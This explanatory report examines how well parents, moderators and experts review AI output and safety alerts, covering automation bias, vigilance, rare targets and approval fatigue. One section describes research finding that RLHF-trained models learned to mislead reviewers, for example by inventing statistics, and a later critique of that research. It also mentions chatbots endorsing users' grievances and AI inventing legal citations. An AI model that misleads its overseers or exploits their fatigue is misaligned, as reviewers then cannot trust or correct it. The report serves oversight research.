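Reviewers who judge single events tend to raise false alarms about isolated remarks and miss slow deterioration. Those who look for patterns over time may catch a sudden crisis late or not at all, and they can mistake heavy use for dependence. Which error is worse depends on the danger, since a few weeks' delay may be tolerable for growing dependence but not for a suicide plan.

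Yu and colleagues suggest that automated detection may need both approaches. A system that sent an alert whenever either rule applied would catch both Leo's decline and Maya's plan, but it would also produce both rules' false alarms. If each rule wrongly flagged 5% of harmless accounts and the rules' errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

The choice also depends on what the reviewer can see. Nobody can find a pattern in a single exchange or a short alert, though a parent may have noticed other changes at home.

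### Untrained raters against specialists

Researchers have measured untrained adults' judgments against those of specialists, but mostly on chatbot replies to people in distress. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. They had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

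Ninety-four American adults rated 90 replies to 30 of the posts, with about three people judging each reply. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of those replies. Both groups looked for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the user's account of events or judgement of other people, or intensifying the emotion).

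Agreeing with a user can be appropriate, for example when someone really has treated them badly. But a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a teenager that their friends are all against them could make a quarrel worse, even if it sounds kind.

The table shows how well the lay raters' majority vote matched the instances that both trained raters had marked as present or absent. The last column gives the kappa for agreement between the two trained raters.

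| Behaviour | Lay hit rate | Lay false-alarm rate | Agreement between trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 0.40 |

The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 confirmed instances of endorsement. With so few instances, their true hit rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also agreed only moderately about endorsement, just as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed about harm. Counting only instances that both trained raters agreed on makes the comparison fairer, but it probably leaves out the hardest cases.

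Individual lay raters agreed very little about endorsement, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.08. Averaging their scores helped. The average lay score agreed with the average trained score at 0.41, although two language models that scored the same replies did better, at 0.63 and 0.65. A company can average several contract raters' scores this way, but a parent usually judges alone or with one other adult who knows the same child.

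The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful whether the chatbot played a friend (2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4) or a therapist (2.78). Yet across nearly 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed users' views more and reframed them less than the therapist did. A company that asks untrained raters only which reply is more helpful would probably miss this difference.

Lay raters also seem to give chatbots too much credit for sounding kind. They reported soothing in 41% of the instances where both trained raters found none. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar bias. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication, and their agreement with the experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. These ratings measured empathy, not safety, but a reviewer who is easily reassured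 by a warm tone may overlook bad advice.

There is less evidence on medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. There were too few raters to establish whether laypeople recognise good medical advice, but the ChatGPT result is a reason not to assume that a clear answer is correct.

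None of these studies specifically recruited parents as lay raters, but *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models respond to prompts involving children, used a panel of 30 parents, some of whom were unfamiliar with AI. When a second parent independently judged 30 prompts that another parent had already labelled, the two agreed 78% of the time. Kappa was 0.525, which implies about 54% agreement by chance. The paper calls this moderate agreement and attributes it to borderline cases.

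That figure measures how much the parents agreed with each other, not their accuracy. The researchers used the parents' labels as a reference for calibrating an automated judge, so nobody assessed whether the labels themselves were correct. They gave the categories that needed clinical knowledge, such as emotional dependency and major mental illness, to a clinical psychologist, so parents did not label some of the conversations that matter most for an alert.

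People without clinical training can agree more closely when they work together on a definition. For *YouthSafe* (2025), two researchers with doctorates, one in youth digital safety and one in AI, and an undergraduate labelled excerpts from 344 real conversations between teenagers and chatbots. Their agreement on whether an excerpt was risky reached 0.84. This figure isn't directly comparable with the parents' result, because the material and procedure differed and the three weren't typical lay reviewers. High agreement also doesn't rule out that all three made the same mistakes.

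No published study appears to have measured how accurately parents judge real alerts about their own children as they arrive. The 60% hit rate in Chi and colleagues' study should not be used as an estimate, because those raters were judging a chatbot's reply to a stranger, whereas a parent has to judge whether their own child is in danger.

### What parents know about their child

Parents' main advantage is that they know things about their child that the conversation doesn't show. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said their judgement depended on the young person's maturity, intentions, past trauma and mental health. One expert named isolation, obsessive behaviour and interference with school, family and hobbies as warning signs. Parents can often see these directly. Some hospitals use parents' knowledge in a similar way, treating a parent's worry as a reason to re-examine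 a child.

In the earlier example, about 12% of unreviewed alerts concerned a real danger. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of teenagers in danger have recently withdrawn from their friends, compared with 10% of the others who trigger alerts. A parent who has noticed such a withdrawal should then raise the probability of danger from 12% to about 41%.

Reassuring information lowers the probability that a case is dangerous. Suppose that 60% of harmless cases have an innocent explanation that the parent can confirm, such as a school assignment, but that 20% of dangerous cases seem to have one too. Confirming the explanation lowers the probability to about 4%. A parent who considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm should still act, because that parent's threshold for acting is about 3%. These percentages are invented, and teenagers in trouble may hide it well, but the example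 shows how a parent with no clinical training could improve on the judgment of a specialist who has only the transcript.

Parents also know their family's values, although this does not necessarily make them better at detecting danger. One mother in Yu and colleagues' study objected that a romantic chat undermined the commitment she had tried to teach her children, which a stranger could not have judged for her. But the researchers point out that experts may see a reply affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction as supportive, while more conservative parents may see it as harmful. Whether a parent who flags that reply has scored a hit or a false alarm depends on whose definition of risk applies. One expert warned that a chatbot that openly contradicted a family's views could put the young person at risk.

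All of these advantages depend on the parent knowing that the child uses a chatbot, and many parents don't know. Driscoll and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Awareness may well have risen since then, after the lawsuits and the introduction of parental controls. The parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed were probably better informed than most, since 23 of the 24 had used a chatbot themselves and 21 said their child had. Even so, 10 of those 21 had neither monitored their child's use nor adjusted any settings.

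A parent who doesn't know about an account is unlikely to link to it or receive its alerts. Suppose that the 64% figure still held, that every parent who knew about an account linked to it, and that teenagers in danger were as likely as others to have a parent who knew. Only 36% of dangerous conversations would take place on linked accounts. If the company's software and staff together passed on 72% of those, as in the earlier example, parents would hear about 26% of all dangerous conversations, before counting any errors in their own judgement.

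## Why reviewers let wrong AI output pass

The lay raters in the studies so far mostly formed their own view of a conversation or a reply, but people who review AI systems often see the software's assessment first. A moderator opens a conversation that software has already labelled "low risk", and a parent gets an alert only because screening software has flagged a problem. They then have to judge both the case and how far to trust the software.

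Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice when available evidence shows it is wrong. A parent who believes a wrong alert that gives no details is not showing this bias, because they have nothing to check the alert against and more care would not help. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of overruling a machine that is right.

### How a wrong verdict gets approved

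Suppose a contract moderator checks conversations that software has already sorted. In one, a sixteen-year-old girl who is giving away her things writes about herself as a character in a story. The software has labelled the conversation "low risk" and added that the user is drafting a short story.

Because the moderator sees the label first, she reads the conversation to check whether it could be a short story, and it could. Without the label, she might have asked who the girl was. The software's explanation is also clear and specific. A colleague who writes like that has usually read the conversation carefully, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a commentary rather than an experiment, adds that such errors may leave no obvious trace, so nothing prompts the user to check.

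If the moderator doubts the label, she may be unable to check it, because she can't phone the girl or see her other conversations and has no training in how teenagers talk about suicide. Suppose also that agreeing with the label takes one click, while overruling it requires a written reason that a supervisor will read. She can blame the software if she approves a wrong label, but she alone is responsible if she overrules a correct one. After a few hundred correct labels, alert fatigue (the habit of approving or dismissing alerts without examining them) makes agreeing even easier.

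Reviewers don't always check AI output, even when checking is easy. A lawyer can look up a court case in minutes, yet Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. When told about one of them, he promised it would not happen again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris business school, lists more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts have dealt with AI errors. Some of those filings came from people without a lawyer, and the total doesn't show how often lawyers catch such errors.

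### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the standard reassurance about AI is that a human will check its work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this by having 1,339 Greek teachers check a mark that was deliberately wrong.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and whether the exercise had four correct answers or one. The fair mark was 8 for four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for one correct answer, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers call its distance from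 the fair mark the grading fairness gap. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted difference accounts for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. For harsh marks, it is 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. The paper's headline figure is this 22%, which describes the size of the gap, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. The unadjusted difference is smaller, at 0.20 points or about 14%.

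The AI label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, but the interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

Many teachers did not fully correct the suggested mark, whoever it came from. Even when they believed a colleague had suggested it and could count the correct answers on the list, their final marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was too harsh and 1.9 points if it was too generous. Nobody graded these exercises without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the teachers' own ideas about marking.

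A wrong "low risk" label is more like a lenient mark than a harsh one. If this loose analogy holds, reviewers would often accept the label, and about as often from software as from a colleague.

After marking, the teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. In the harsh scenario, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two figures overlap because the researchers analysed each quality separately. Since the ratings came after the marks, some teachers may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper is also inconsistent about ability. Its mediation analysis, which produced these percentages, implies that teachers rated the AI as more able than the colleague, but its descriptive results show that they rated it as less able.

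The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou said that the people one might expect to be the most critical users were the most likely to defer. The claim is more cautious in the paper, because some estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

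### Noticing an error and acting on it

Goulas and her colleagues only pretended that an AI had graded the work, but Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, hid errors among the scores that a real AI system gave to teaching videos. Twelve experts, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score.

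In the instructions, the researchers warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them. The researchers did not mention there that they had moved some scores by at least two points. After they discarded altered scores that were not clearly wrong or could not be checked from the video, 26 planted errors remained.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching the error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also rejected 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%), but the difference may be due to chance, since there were only 9 errors of the first kind and 17 of the second. The Greek teachers, by contrast, ended up further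 from the fair mark when the suggested mark was too generous.

Planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores in this comparison, far more than most companies would tolerate in a real product. If 10 of every 1,000 AI verdicts were wrong and reviewers performed as these experts did, they would catch 4 of the 10 errors and also challenge 99 correct verdicts. About 96% of their objections would be mistaken.

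The experts often recognised an error without changing their own score. They revised their scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was about right. Not revising was usually harmless in this study, because the expert's first score was already on record and the wrong AI score did not replace it. By the paper's figures, only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a planted error.

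In a workplace, an AI system's output often stands unless someone overrules it. A moderator who doubts a "low risk" label but moves on to the next case then lets the label pass. The damage from automation bias therefore depends partly on whether the default is the system's output or the reviewer's own judgement.

AI advice also helped these experts. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the AI's. But when a video on cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, the AI flagged the error, whereas all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially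 correct. One of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it, and a reviewer without that knowledge can't catch the AI's errors on the subject either.

### Trained tutors and untrained adults

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how 47 trained tutors and 48 adults recruited online handled AI advice. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant going beyond "good job" to praise something specific the student did, preferably their effort. Everyone first completed a short training module, so the non-tutors were not complete novices.

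Each participant judged 20 examples without AI and 80 with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, displayed in four ways. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right 80% of the time. The table averages the four rounds with advice. The paper's own overall figures, such as 66% and 74% for following wrong advice, also include the round without AI.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, with AI |
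|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on examples where the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Wrong on examples where the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 72% | 71% | 75% |

The examples that the AI got wrong were hard for people too. Without advice, both the tutors and the non-tutors failed on more than half of them. Wrong advice raised the failure rate by 18 percentage points among the tutors and 26 among the non-tutors. Correct advice helped both groups, but it helped the non-tutors more because they followed it more consistently, and the tutors ended up less accurate overall.

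Reviewers need to be willing to overrule the AI and able to tell when they should. Training that mainly makes them more willing will lead them to reject more of the AI's verdicts, right and wrong alike, so they will miss fewer of its errors but spoil more of its correct answers. Training that improves their judgement of the cases can reduce both kinds of error. The tutors seem to have been willing to overrule the AI without being better judges of the cases, because without AI they were no more accurate than the non-tutors. Their training might not be the cause, however, because they were also much younger (22 on average, against 39) and the researchers could not assign people to be tutors at random.

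Participants also followed the AI's advice more often when it gave written reasons, whether the advice was right or wrong. Highlighting the relevant words in the example had no significant effect on how often they followed either right or wrong advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds on an example when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation.

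In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two experiments with practising physicians and concluded that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Researchers disagree about how much warnings help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments set in a medical context and concluded that they made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases. Megalokonomou thinks that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Both could be right, since warnings may help a little but not enough. Dong and colleagues' experts missed more than half of the planted errors even though they had been told to verify.

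### Answers trained to win approval

In the studies above, the AI's mistakes were accidental or planted. Training can also unintentionally make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. If the judges can't tell correct answers from wrong but convincing ones, the training rewards both.

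In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models of the time. In one task, 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They could consult the text the question was about, but it was far too long to read in that time. They also saw the model's choice and its argument for it. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it.

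RLHF hardly made the models more accurate, but reviewers approved more of their wrong answers. For the reading questions, the approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reviewers put in as much effort after RLHF as before, still using the full three minutes for the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. With one version of the training, they misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

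Some of the models' techniques took advantage of how reviewers judge work they can't fully check. One reviewer agreed with an answer because of statistics that the model had invented. After RLHF, the models also contradicted themselves less often when arguing for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. These were usually few and simple, and wrong programs could pass all of them.

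Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original code and found that the software had cut the texts so short during training that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that scored the answers was not given the text. Since the trained model could rarely work out the right answer, it could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

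When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The sign of misleading behaviour they were looking for, a rising score with falling accuracy, disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human reviewers. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

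The criticism affects the claim about training much more than the measurements of the reviewers. Reviewers who had the source text approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, regardless of how the models came to write them. A parent or moderator who can't consult any source is in a weaker position to spot wrong answers.

### Whether review improves the result

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make the overall result worse. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in safety-critical work perform worse. People can also make good AI output worse when they work on it.

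Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a trial at Yale in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced peers graded the results out of 7. On self-contained analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people using any of the models averaged 4.34.

The quality of the model made almost no difference to the final grade. Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people who used them raised this to about 4.3. The strongest models scored 5 or 6 alone, and a few averaged above 6, but people who used them also ended up at about 4.3. Merali concludes that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they lower the quality of anything much better towards their own level.

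Merali's participants were producing work with a chatbot, though, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject has fewer ways to spoil a good answer. Merali also collected the models' solo answers separately, so a participant who scored 4 with a strong model may never have seen a draft worth 6. But participants had reason to submit the best version they could get, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Many still scored below 5, which suggests that some either failed to ask for a better answer or failed to recognise one.

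For yes-or-no verdicts, simple arithmetic shows when review reduces the number of errors. Let *e* be the share of the machine's verdicts that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer overrules, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer overrules. Review reduces errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In Chen and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 20 of every 100 examples. The non-tutors corrected about 4 of these errors but made about 9 correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. The tutors corrected about 6 errors but made about 14 correct answers wrong, lowering accuracy to 72%. If people overruled correct and incorrect answers at these rates however accurate the AI was, their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 35% of the time.

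This arithmetic treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose software labels 1,000 conversations "low risk" and 10 of those labels are wrong. Reviewers who overruled the software as often as the non-tutors did would catch 2 of the 10 dangerous conversations and raise false alarms on 107 harmless ones. Reviewers who overruled it as often as the tutors did would catch 3 and raise about 179 false alarms. The tutors' approach produces more errors in total, but a parent who considers a miss more than about 72 times as bad as a false alarm should still prefer it.

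## How much a reviewer can check before accuracy falls

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study needed only seconds per example. A teenager's conversation with a chatbot can take much longer to read, up to 40 minutes for some of the full logs in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. Yu and colleagues planned to show each participant eight excerpts, but in a pilot with five experts, reading and discussing them took more than four hours, or over half an hour per excerpt. The researchers halved the number and usually split the interview into two sessions to avoid tiring participants. A moderator would be quicker because they don't have to think aloud or answer an interviewer's questions, but they would still have to read the conversation.

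### How many reviewers 1,134 alerts need

The automatic screen in the earlier example sends 1,134 alerts a week to human review. The table shows how many full-time reviewers that takes, at 37.5 hours a week each. The six-minute review time is an assumption, meant to cover reading a short conversation and recording the decision.

| Time per alert | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
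| 6 minutes for every alert | 113 | 3 |
| 6 minutes for nine alerts in ten, 40 minutes for the tenth | 178 | 5 |
| 40 minutes for every alert | 756 | 20 |

These figures are for reviewers who spend all their working hours on alerts. If they instead spend 25 hours a week on alerts and the rest on breaks, training and discussing hard cases, the company needs about 5, 7 or 30 people.

The middle row shows how easily a company can understaff its review team. A company that plans for six minutes per alert hires three people. If one alert in ten turns out to need the full log, the team is about 65 hours short every week. The reviewers can then let a queue build up, which delays warnings, or read less of each conversation, which a manager is less likely to notice.

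If the same screen ran on all 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, reviewing each alert for six minutes would take about 24,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI sends parental alerts only for teenagers' linked accounts, so its load must be far smaller. The company also describes its review team as small, which suggests its software sends reviewers a much smaller share of accounts than this screen does.

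Even with enough hours, reviewers may miss more dangerous cases because they have been watching for too long, because such cases are rare, because most earlier alerts needed no action, or because their employer allows too little time for each case. It helps to know which of these is happening, since a break may restore a reviewer's attention but won't make dangerous cases more common.

### Watching for too long

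The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. Britain's Royal Air Force noticed it during the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

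Psychologists still disagree about why accuracy falls during a session. Some think that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, and others that the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention. Whatever the cause, a manager can recognize the decline when a reviewer catches fewer known cases late in a session than early in it, and more again after a break.

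Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four that tested it in real work. Two of the four concerned radar, one airport baggage and one breast screening, and their findings did not agree.

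### When long sessions do no harm

English breast screening provides the best evidence against a general rule that accuracy falls with time. Two qualified readers examine each woman's mammograms, which arrive in batches. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and almost 1.2 million women. Both readers worked through half the batches in the same order, but for the other half one reader worked backwards, so each reader's last cases were the other's first.

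Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked through a batch in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order, which was not a significant difference. If attention faded during a batch, using opposite orders should have revealed more cancers, because at least one reader would have been fresh when viewing each woman's images. Readers also disagreed with each other about equally often, in 3.4% of cases with opposite orders and 3.5% with the same order.

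The trial was a weak test of long sessions, because the median batch contained mammograms from only 35 women, or roughly 40 minutes' work. At 30 of the centres, the software also let the second reader look up the first reader's decision. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, adds that the findings apply only to programmes in which two people read each mammogram separately.

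But many readers had worked through several batches without stopping. For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used computer time stamps to follow individual readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
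| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

The readers became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, but the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. By then, most had been reading for over two hours. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch they started from, so difficult cases coming first did not cause it. It also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it is unlikely to have arisen because quicker readers chose longer sessions.

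Results were slightly worse in a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and about 610,000 women. Over the first 100 cases, false recalls fell by 19%, but the number of cancers detected fell too, by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries gradually became more reluctant to recall women. In England this did little harm, perhaps because the readers had been recalling many women with only minimal signs of cancer. The Norwegian data were observational, though, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

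Several features of the job could explain why these readers coped better than radar operators. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas a radar signal disappears. The readers set their own pace and chose when to rest. They were qualified, had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and had a strong reason to care about a missed cancer. Pace seems particularly important. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection fell over time when the workload was high but showed little sign of falling when it was low or moderate.

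Even experts tire over a long working day. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of images from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A reviewer can therefore stay accurate through two hours of uninterrupted reading and still make more errors in the eleventh hour of a shift.

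A moderator reading stored conversations is in some ways like a mammogram reader, because the text stays available. Someone watching an AI agent in real time is more like a radar operator, because the agent may have moved on before the person notices a mistake. Fixed breaks every half hour therefore make more sense for live monitoring than for reading transcripts, where reviewers could even raise more false alarms after an interruption. This is an inference from other kinds of work, and moderators differ from mammogram readers in training and often in how much they control their pace.

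### When real cases are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) drew attention to this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a laboratory search task. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in only 1%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

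One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates this reluctance from a loss of ability. It measures ability as *d′* and reluctance as *c*, the criterion:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

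Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 11% has a *d′* of about 2.5 and a *c* of 0, which means no leaning either way. If *c* rises to 0.75 while *d′* stays the same, the hit rate drops to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. The reviewer then misses almost three times as many dangerous cases, despite being no worse at telling them from harmless ones.

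*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals were not measurably less susceptible to the effect than novices.

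The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals published only the striking results. Caruso and colleagues were also unable to obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare the target was. Content moderators seldom learn what happened to the user, so laboratory figures may overstate how reluctant moderators become to flag something.

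Still, the effect appears in clinics, where nobody confirms each decision on the spot. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammogram readers judge the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of the cancers when these were mixed into normal clinical work and 12% when cancers were common. This is compatible with the English results, because a reader can miss more cancers when cancer is rare without getting worse between the start and end of a session.

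Reviewers may be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed results from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

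The base rate in the earlier worked example also happens to be 0.15%, so a person who read randomly chosen accounts would be looking for something about as rare as those items. But about 12% of the alerts that the automatic screen sends to a reviewer are real. Even a mediocre screen therefore reduces the reading and makes real cases less rare among the accounts left to read.

A share of 12% is still low enough to cause reviewers to miss cases. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear 10% of the time or less. Some dangers will also remain very rare among the alerts. If only 2 of the 1,134 alerts concerned a child being abused by a relative, a reviewer used to looking for suicidal statements would see such a case in less than 0.2% of alerts.

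All these experiments involved searching images, which is a different task from reading conversations. A sentence about suicide may be easier to notice than a faint shadow on an X-ray, and a hint of abuse may be harder. The percentages should not be applied directly to conversations, but the reluctance that comes from rarely finding anything could plausibly affect people reviewing conversations too.

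A manager will see this reluctance as a fall in the number of cases a reviewer flags, whether the problems are real or not. The drop in false alarms looks like progress, but the reviewer also misses more real problems, which nobody sees unless someone checks the cases the reviewer let pass. English mammogram readers also flagged fewer women as they went on, and the researchers could tell that this had done no harm only because the screening programme recorded later cancers.

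### Too many alerts that needed no action

Alert fatigue depends on how earlier alerts turned out. If the last 50 warnings were harmless, dismissing the next one unread saves time and is probably safe, so people get into the habit. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving whatever an AI agent asks to do.

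Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's behalf. In its manual mode, it asks permission for individual actions, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a whole plan for approval instead, users reject 39% of the plans.

Careful users could also produce the 97% approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users may also reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they spotted a danger. Measuring whether people catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

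Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

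The fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% is consistent with alert fatigue, although tiredness and boredom could also contribute. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed from the start that such requests were a formality. Shorter sessions would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

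Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so poor results for human reviewers suited its argument. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people might check more carefully if their own files were at risk. Unlike most research on fatigue, though, the result is direct evidence about people who approve an AI agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

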